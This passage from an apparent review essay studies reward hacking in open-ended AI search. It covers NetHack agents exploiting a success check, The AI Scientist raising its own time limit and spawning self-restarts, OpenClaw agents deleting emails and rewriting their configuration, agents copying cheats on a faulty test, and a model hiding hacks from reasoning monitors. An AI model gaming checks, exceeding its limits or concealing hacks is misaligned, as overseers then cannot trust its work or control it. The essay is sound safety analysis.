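2. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse. This made it hallucinate, a state in which the game displays monsters as other, randomly chosen characters.
3. It looked for another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first.
4. If the agent survived long enough, the game at some point displayed that monster as the Oracle. The program that checks for success found an Oracle next to the agent and paid the reward.

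The agent had to avoid fighting back, because a dead monster can't change its appearance. If the game picks one of 400 appearances at random each turn, an agent that kills the monster after five turns has about a 1% chance of seeing it as the Oracle, while one that survives beside it for 300 turns has about a 53% chance.

The agent exploited the success check, which depended on what the game displayed, not on which character was actually there. People had written this check, and it involved no language model.

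### Why weaker explorers missed the flaw

The flaw was present for every agent that attempted the task, but exploiting it requires a long series of unlikely steps, and an agent can't learn a trick it never completes. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no meaningful progress, and neither did agents given any of three novelty bonuses.

Motif's reward made the early steps much more likely. Its agents lived longer and killed more monsters than agents trained on the game score. The messages with the highest rewards also included "You kill the newt!" and questions asking whether to eat a corpse on the floor. An agent that kills monsters and stops at their corpses will eventually eat a yellow mold. Once a few agents had hallucinated the Oracle by accident, the task reward could reinforce the whole sequence.

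In the standard environment, agents could choose to eat but couldn't actually eat most of the items they carried. Klissarov and colleagues changed the game to let them, so agents in earlier studies played a slightly different game. The paper doesn't say whether the change helped the agents eat the mold.

### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own, but an agent trained on their sum behaves in a way nobody wanted. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. The expected task reward is 50 times the chance of success.

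| Behaviour | Motif's reward | Expected task reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fight and survive on the first level | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Eat a mold and wait beside a monster | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Go down to the real Oracle | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

An agent trained only on Motif's reward fights and survives, which is harmless, but an agent trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward hallucinates. Hallucinating would also be the best strategy for an agent trained only on the task reward, but in practice that agent never earns the reward, so it doesn't learn to hallucinate.

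This makes the term slightly misleading. Agents had no particular reason to hallucinate the Oracle under Motif's reward. The task reward did give them a reason, so it was flawed from the start, but agents trained on it alone seemed harmless because they had no practical way to discover the trick. Designers who test each reward separately could miss such a flaw when a reward is too sparse for agents to learn from.

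The fix was to count a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents with both rewards still found the Oracle under the new rule, though less often. Klissarov and colleagues report no further exploit, so the fix seems to have worked in their experiments.

Agents did not always exploit the old check either. When the researchers reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning much, agents learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. With the standard wording, agents earned the Oracle reward much more consistently when the largest of three language models had done the judging. Since those agents usually earned it by hallucinating, the more capable judge probably led to more exploitation.

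### Puzzles with false descriptions

The part that failed in ACES was a language model, rather than ordinary code as in Motif. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, which invents programming puzzles. Like FunSearch, it searches by trial and error without retraining its language model.

ACES sorts puzzles into an archive by the combination of programming skills they require, such as recursion and hashing. The skills come from a list of 20, which gives about 21,700 possible combinations. To generate puzzles, the system picks a target combination and gives a language model three existing puzzles as examples. The model then writes new puzzles that are meant to require those skills. A solver attempts each puzzle 50 times, and the system discards any puzzle the solver never solves. Finally,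 a labelling model lists the skills each remaining puzzle requires, which determines its place in the archive.

In early experiments, the generator often wrote simple, generic puzzles whose descriptions listed requested skills that the puzzles didn't require. The labeller accepted these descriptions, so the archive appeared to contain puzzles for rare combinations of skills. The system kept choosing these puzzles as examples, which led the generator to produce more like them. If each false description led to one more in every round, their number would double each round.

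The generator's network never changed, so it couldn't learn from the labeller's mistakes. It only had to write an exaggerated description now and then, because the search copied the ones that worked. Dharna and colleagues describe the generator as lying to the labeller, which suggests more of a strategy than the mechanism needs.

Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by having a language model describe each finished puzzle without telling it which skills had been requested. The labeller then received the puzzle, a solution and this new description. (In the retelling by Dharna and colleagues, the labeller received only the code, but the original paper is the better guide.)

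To check the labels' accuracy, the researchers labelled 60 puzzles themselves. About 71% of the skills that the labeller listed were correct, and it found 75% of the skills that the researchers had listed. They also measured variety using two networks that had played no part in ACES's search, and ACES's puzzles were again more varied than those of the methods they compared it with. Pourcel and colleagues say only that the fix "mitigates" the problem, but the greater variety is good evidence that the fix largely worked, because false labels alone would not have made the puzzles themselves more varied.

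ACES measures difficulty by how often the solver fails, which is harder to fake than a language model's opinion. But Pourcel and colleagues point out a loophole. A puzzle that accepted any answer at random one time in 50 would have about a 64% chance of being solved at least once in 50 attempts, which would keep it in the archive, and it would usually look extremely difficult. They did not see this happen in their experiments.

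### A search that fooled its own scoring model

Rainbow Teaming searches for varied test prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe answers, so that developers can correct these weaknesses. In an early version, another model scored each answer by the probability that it was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest scores.

Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search began to find prompts so unlike the scoring model's training data that the model classified safe answers as unsafe. The archive filled with prompts that seemed to reveal weaknesses but didn't.

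The search again exploited the evaluator, though here it did not need to include any false claims. A search that tries enough unusual text will find some that the scoring model rates too highly, and it will keep that text. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares candidates with one another, which Samvelyan says was more resistant to the problem. The account gives no error rate for either version, so it doesn't show how much the change helped.

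This failure mainly wasted effort, but it could also have misled developers about the model they were testing. They might have spent time correcting answers that were already safe and missed real weaknesses.

### Every story becomes a wedding

While Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, his team trained a language model to write text that another model would rate as positive. They accidentally trained it too far, and it steered every story towards a wedding party, however the story began. Usually the transition made sense, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Those who examined the model tried it only on the openings of fictional stories.

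Christiano's explanation is that the scoring model was not very good at recognising positive text and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If it gave a wedding 0.99, a family reunion 0.95 and a quiet reconciliation 0.85, the wedding would score highest in almost any story, even one about two estranged brothers, where a reconciliation might be the best ending.

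The trained model exploited this small difference in the scoring model's confidence. The difference would hardly matter if someone used the scoring model to sort ordinary stories, but training amplified it until every story had the same theme. Training also would not push the model to vary its endings if its thousandth wedding received the same reward as its first.

Dharna and colleagues mention no fix for this case. A reward that shrank with repetition, as Motif's does within a game, would have reduced the number of weddings, though the model might have switched to the next most reliable theme, such as birthdays.

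### Agents that work with real software

A language model that writes and runs code can change the conditions of its own experiment. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and two universities, uses language models to propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers. Dharna and colleagues report that when one experiment exceeded the two-hour limit set for each experiment, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the program start itself again, which led to endless copies and a crash.

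The researchers had put the limit in code that the system could edit. They say such attempts are easy to notice and correct for now, but expect more capable agents to find less obvious ways around these limits.

Testers can also be wrong about whether a limit exists. Suppose they instruct an agent to carry out a security test and tell it that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. If the agent trusts the instructions more than signs that its surroundings are real, it could break into an outside system while doing as instructed.

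The models exploited a missing boundary, rather than a reward, and the testers wrongly believed that boundary was in place. Language contributed because the models gave more weight to a false statement in the instructions than to what they could observe. One of the agents on the simulated island had a similar but much smaller problem when it kept relying on its false note about placing blocks.

### How often do agents cheat?

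These reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured it in 17 experiments with language-model agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct program failed. If the test required 2 + 2 to equal 5, for example, an honest agent could submit a correct program anyway, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent would write a program that returned 5 for that one case, which the instructions forbade.

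Some agents worked alone. Others belonged to teams with a shared record of the programs that teammates had submitted, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The table shows how often agents cheated, all using the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
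| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheated | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheated | 44% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw a cheat then cheated too. Rejecting a cheat stops it from looking permitted, but agents can still see from it how to pass the faulty test.

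The difference between 7% and 33% came mostly from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said, accurately, that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Cheating spread through the shared record much as false descriptions spread through ACES's archive. In both systems, past work served as an example for new work, and a faulty evaluator had marked some bad examples as good.

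Cheating also carried over to new problems within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, compared with 32% if their first record had been empty. When a new agent took over and received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

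One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so no developer's models are clearly safer in every setting.

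These rates are probably much higher than those in ordinary programming, because honest work could not pass the tests. In most of the experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. The models did not learn from rewards during the experiments, so the results don't show how often an agent learns to exploit a flawed reward during training.

### Do language models make these failures worse?

Dharna and colleagues argue that language models "supercharge" the failures of earlier systems. The alternative view is that a better search only reveals flaws that were already there. Their collection includes evidence for both views.

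Agents can fool a judge even when no language model is involved. In a 2017 experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Agents without language guidance have also exploited NetHack's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters, although the aim of the game is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon.

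The alternative view fits the Oracle case well, because the flawed check existed before Motif did. It doesn't fit ACES, Rainbow Teaming or the wedding stories, where the flaw was in a learned model that the designers had added to the evaluator. Replacing a simple measure with such a model makes it possible to search for things that are hard to specify, but the search can then exploit the model's flaws.

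"Supercharge" also suggests that language makes unintended solutions more common, which the case reports can't establish. An agent that never completes a task can't complete it in an unintended way, so counting exploits alone will make the better explorer look worse. The share of successes that are unintended is a fairer measure. For Motif on the Oracle task, this share was close to 100% with one prompt and apparently much lower with another that meant nearly the same thing. The share can't be calculated for agents without language because they hardly ever succeeded.

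Prior knowledge can also steer an agent away from an exploit. OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing Minecraft and then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The item was useless, but it earned the reward. A version with extra training on the first few minutes of people's games did not use the glitch, probably because it could already craft items properly. This prior knowledge came from video, but knowledge from a language model could plausibly have the same effect.

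The Motif experiments include one direct comparison of this kind. A NetHack player starts with a pet, and killing it raises the score, although most human players wouldn't do this. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained only on Motif's reward did so 33.4% of the time, although this figure varied a lot between runs. They still achieved a higher score than the agents trained on the score itself.

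That benefit depended on the judge's instructions. With the standard prompt, messages about harming the pet received some of the lowest rewards. When Klissarov and colleagues told the judge to prefer agents that engage in combat, "Really attack the little dog?" was among the messages that rose most in the ranking.

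## Proposals for keeping open-ended search within acceptable bounds

In most of these cases, researchers repaired a flaw after an agent or a search had exploited it, for example by no longer counting a hallucinated Oracle as a success. Such repairs work less well for an open-ended search, because it is meant to keep producing things nobody has seen before. The alternative is to limit in advance what the search can produce, or what people take from it, without losing the discoveries.

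### Why indirect control is difficult

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search is hard to control because its designers specify so little of the result. Instead of turning what they want into a score, as they would in an ordinary search, they set up incentives and conditions that they hope will lead to something good, much as a regulator sets rules for an economy without choosing its products.

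Open-ended search can depart from its designers' aims in what the search favours and in what the agent learns. In OMNI, for example, the designers want useful skills, but the search favours tasks that a language model rates as interesting, and an agent trained this way may pick up habits that match neither. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this with evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction and produced animals that feel hunger. Hunger helped people survive when food was scarce, but it now leads many to overeat.

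They don't think every mismatch is bad. People can question the desires that evolution gave them and pursue justice or art instead, so it might even be desirable for an open-ended search to produce agents that go beyond its incentives. Most safety research tries to prevent this. But evolution is a doubtful guide because it is a single case, and the people who approve of the outcome are part of it.

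Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between control and creativity with two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which probably also slows work on the technology. Nobody knows how to design a system that keeps most of the benefit with little of the risk.

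Their evidence on whether people can steer such systems is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great damage without affecting the pest. One difference is that breeders inspect every generation and choose which animals reproduce, while nobody could correct the toads after their release. This suggests that frequent selection gives more control than careful starting conditions.

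Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a way to measure how predictable a search is. Researchers would run it for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies ended up producing similar things, researchers could test one to learn something about the others.

### One definition, two conclusions

Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because they define a system as open-ended for people only if people can keep learning from what it produces. If its products become too complex to understand, people can no longer supervise it, but it also stops being open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat safety as part of the minimum specification of any system worth building. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, since the right safeguards may depend on the system's design.

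This argument addresses incomprehensible results better than harmful ones. People could easily learn from a recipe for a new poison, for example. Hughes and colleagues also recognise that danger, but their definition does not exclude it.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, use the same definition but emphasise the requirement of novelty. They write the estimated risk of a product A as

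R(A) = E[h(A) | M],

where h(A) is the harm it would do, M is what the observer knows at the time, and E means the expected value. A product is acceptably safe if this risk is below a chosen limit. But an open-ended system always has something less predictable still to come, so a safety test that today's products pass may say little about next year's. Sheth and colleagues conclude that testing has to continue for as long as the search does, and that safety work should come before large-scale deployment.

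Unpredictable products aren't necessarily harmful, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment. The definition is also somewhat reassuring, because it means an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any particular product. This supports testing repeatedly rather than only once at the start.

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. They don't prove this, and it seems too strong, because a more accurate safety check could allow more novel results and block more harmful ones without slowing the search.

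All three papers rely on argument and reported cases, and Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations. Of the six main proposals, rewarding only verified results has the best experimental support, though the experiments measured performance rather than harm. Experiments on rules stated in words give mixed results, and limits on actions have worked in individual cases. No study in this literature has directly tested the arguments for retraining the judge, penalising side effects or testing in a second simulation.

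### Retraining the judge

Zhang and colleagues expect any judge of interestingness to fail once a search optimises against it. If a task generator learned to produce whatever OMNI's language model called interesting, the label would eventually mean very little. They suggest having people rate the judge's choices and retraining it on those ratings as often as necessary. They call this open-endedness with human feedback and leave it for future work.

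Suppose a judge wrongly approves one worthless task in 1,000. If a search generates a million worthless tasks, the judge will approve 1,000 of them. If people rate a sample of those and retraining the judge on their ratings cuts its error rate to one in 10,000, it will approve only 100 of the next million. The improvement lasts only until the search finds a new kind of task that the judge overrates.

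People can also be fooled, as they were by the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A more basic objection is that people may find a dangerous discovery interesting, so even a judge that learned their interests perfectly could steer a search towards it. Developers could ask raters about harm separately. They could also have another language model do some of the rating, which would be much cheaper, but a model similar to the judge may share its mistakes.

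Ecoffet and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human choices made novelty search more efficient. They suggest studying whether such choices also make its products safer.

### Rules stated in words

Designers can also tell a language-model agent what it must not do. Sheth and colleagues suggest principles that apply in every situation, and have language models reason about whether each action complies. A rule such as "do not delete anything without asking" is quick to write and covers situations its writer did not foresee.

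Agents do not always obey written rules. The instructions in Vaid's programming experiments forbade cheating, but most GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A written rule can therefore work well, but its effect depends on the model and on what else the model has read.

An agent can also lose a rule it was given. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent running on a system called OpenClaw. The agent's owner had told it to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the system compressed the conversation and dropped the instruction. The agent started deleting emails, and the owner couldn't stop it remotely. Another OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

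One remedy for an agent forgetting a rule is to enforce the rule outside the agent, with a program that blocks every deletion until the owner confirms it. The program is less flexible than an instruction in words, because it blocks only what its programmer listed.

### Limits on actions

The fusion team did something similar when it ruled out one use of the coils, and its agent found another way to control the plasma. But the team knew what to forbid only because the physicists had recognised the danger.

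Sheth and colleagues suggest a more cautious method, in which the agent explores only within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. Suppose engineers know that a robot arm is safe at speeds up to 1 metre per second, and each test may exceed the highest safe speed so far by 0.1. The arm needs ten successful tests to reach 2 metres per second. If it becomes dangerous above some speed in that range, no test exceeds that speed by more than 0.1.

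This works if harm increases gradually, but a dangerous region can cut the agent off from a safe one. If the arm shakes violently between 1.5 and 1.7 metres per second but runs smoothly at 1.8, the agent will stop when the shaking starts and never discover the smooth range. Many surprising solutions may lie beyond an obvious danger, because people tend not to look there. For behaviour that has no natural measure of distance, Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could estimate novelty and risk, but errors in its estimates would then carry over into the limit.

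Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark that would measure this trade-off. A search receives lists of wanted and unwanted kinds of result, and has to find good examples of the wanted kinds without ever producing a good example of an unwanted kind. In a simpler version, it has to find as many different policies as possible without testing one that crashes into a wall. In both versions, the search must predict which attempts would be unacceptable before making them. Ecoffet and colleagues think the meanings of the categories might help, and language would be a natural way to supply those meanings.

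### Penalties for side effects

Hughes and colleagues regard open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, so they hope that methods for making ordinary reinforcement learning safer will carry over. One such method penalises an agent for large changes to its surroundings. In its simplest form,

total reward = task reward − λ × number of side effects,

where λ is a weight that the designers choose.

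Suppose a robot earns 10 for loading a van and loses λ for each object it changes, with λ set to 2. If it breaks three lamps on the way, it scores 10 − 6 = 4, so it has a good reason to be careful. Another robot rearranges 20 shelves while loading the van, so that every later load takes half as long, and scores 10 − 40 = −30. Lowering λ to 0.2 raises its score to 6, but the robot that broke the lamps then scores 9.4. For any positive λ, breaking three lamps scores better than rearranging 20 shelves, because the penalty counts changes regardless of whether they are good.

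Designers could instead penalise only changes that are hard to undo, so the agent could move shelves but would be penalised for breaking a lamp. That would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with side effects that nobody measures, such as the strain on the fusion machine.

### Simulation before use

Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks to appear when agents move from a simulation to the real world. Since tests with real robots are slow and expensive, they suggest using two simulations. The agent trains in the less accurate one, and researchers then test it in the more accurate one, which stands in for reality. An easy way to create the second simulation is to change some of the physical constants in the first.

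Testing an agent in a second simulator would catch solutions that depend on a flaw in only one of them. The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes would fail in a simulator that let agents push themselves along only when standing on the ground. But if both simulators left out the same danger, the agent would pass both tests.

An agent must not be able to change the limits placed on it. The AI Scientist raised its own time limit, which its designers had put in code that it could edit. A simulation can confine an agent's actions, but any harmful knowledge the search produces, such as a dangerous recipe, gets out as soon as somebody reads the results. Somebody therefore has to decide who may read them.

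### Rewards only for verified results

Another option is to reward novelty only when an independent verifier accepts the result. ExTra's bonus works this way, and FunSearch kept only programs that its evaluator could score. Both did well, so verification can still allow many new ideas.

A search may produce programs that tamper with the verifier, as some did by altering the stored answer they were supposed to match. Developers can run the verifier where the search cannot change it, and recheck the final results with a second verifier whose scores the search never received.

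A harder problem is that a correct result can still be harmful. A verifier that tests whether a chemical kills insects won't detect that it also kills fish. Dharna and colleagues therefore recommend combining rigorous verification with carefully limited objectives and human scientific judgement. Human judgement adds another check, but people have to understand the result well enough to assess it.

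Strict verification can also discard stepping stones, as ExTra's does. Developers can reduce this loss by verifying only the results that leave the search, so that odd intermediate results survive inside it. The agent then has less incentive to produce results that will pass the verifier.

### Does written reasoning reveal unwanted solutions?

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act. Sheth and colleagues suggest requiring this so that people can spot failures. This would be an advantage over agents such as Motif's, whose networks produce no explanation. But the reasoning is useful only as long as it mentions what the agent is doing.

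Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). By the end of the run, terms related to reward hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions had increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

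If the signs of hacking are a good guide to the number of hacks, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell from 888 to about 801, while unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459. The reasoning therefore still revealed nearly two thirds of the hacks. The problem had grown, but anybody who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half.

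In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. This gives developers who want the reasoning to stay informative a reason not to penalise what a model writes in it.

Leaving the reasoning unpenalised doesn't guarantee that it is complete. Even at the start of Google's run, about one hack in nine went unmentioned in the reasoning. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew when it came out because the test for this didn't exist yet. For this reason, Anthropic treats reasoning transcripts with caution and also examines how a model's behaviour changes when researchers alter the conditions. Written reasoning can therefore alert people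 to an unintended solution, but finding no mention of one is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### A greenhouse with two surprises

An example shows why a stricter filter doesn't solve the central problem. Suppose a search for ways to grow tomatoes with less heating fuel produces two plans. One lets the greenhouse get much colder at night than growers normally allow and makes up for it with extra warmth on sunny days. It works and saves a lot of fuel. The other saves just as much by keeping the vents shut while a gas heater runs, but carbon monoxide can build up and poison anybody who walks in.

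A language model rates each plan from 0 to 10 by how far it departs from normal practice, and a filter blocks plans with high ratings. The good cold-night plan gets an 8 and the dangerous closed-vent plan gets a 7, so any filter strict enough to block the dangerous plan also blocks the good one. A filter that blocks only ratings of 8 or higher would block the good plan and allow the dangerous one.

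Over many plans, the ratings may do somewhat better than that. Suppose the search produces 100 good surprises and 100 harmful ones, and the harmful ones tend to get higher ratings. The last two columns give the net value when each good surprise is worth 1 and each harmful one costs either 1 or 10:

| Filter | Good plans kept | Harmful plans let through | Net value if harm costs 1 | Net value if harm costs 10 |
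| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | −900 |
| Blocks ratings of 9 and above | 85 | 70 | 15 | −615 |
| Blocks ratings of 7 and above | 40 | 20 | 20 | −160 |
| Blocks ratings of 5 and above | 8 | 2 | 6 | −12 |
| Blocks every surprise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate filter is best when harm is minor, but when harm is serious the best filter blocks every surprise, which leaves little point in running an open-ended search. This fits Sheth and colleagues' view that exploration can be much freer in art and games than in medicine or robotics.

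Better information changes the result more than a stricter filter does. Suppose the growers instead try every plan for a week in a small, empty greenhouse with a gas meter, and this stops 95 of the harmful plans and wrongly rejects 5 of the good ones. The net value is 90 if each harmful plan that gets through subtracts 1, and 45 if it subtracts 10, before accounting for the resources used in the trials. The search is slower, but it keeps nearly all of its good surprises.

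The trial works because somebody thought to measure the gas, and because a week of bad air in an empty greenhouse does no lasting damage. Without the meter, the closed-vent plan would have looked like a success. Even a small trial of releasing a new insect to pollinate the tomatoes could do permanent harm if some of the insects escaped.
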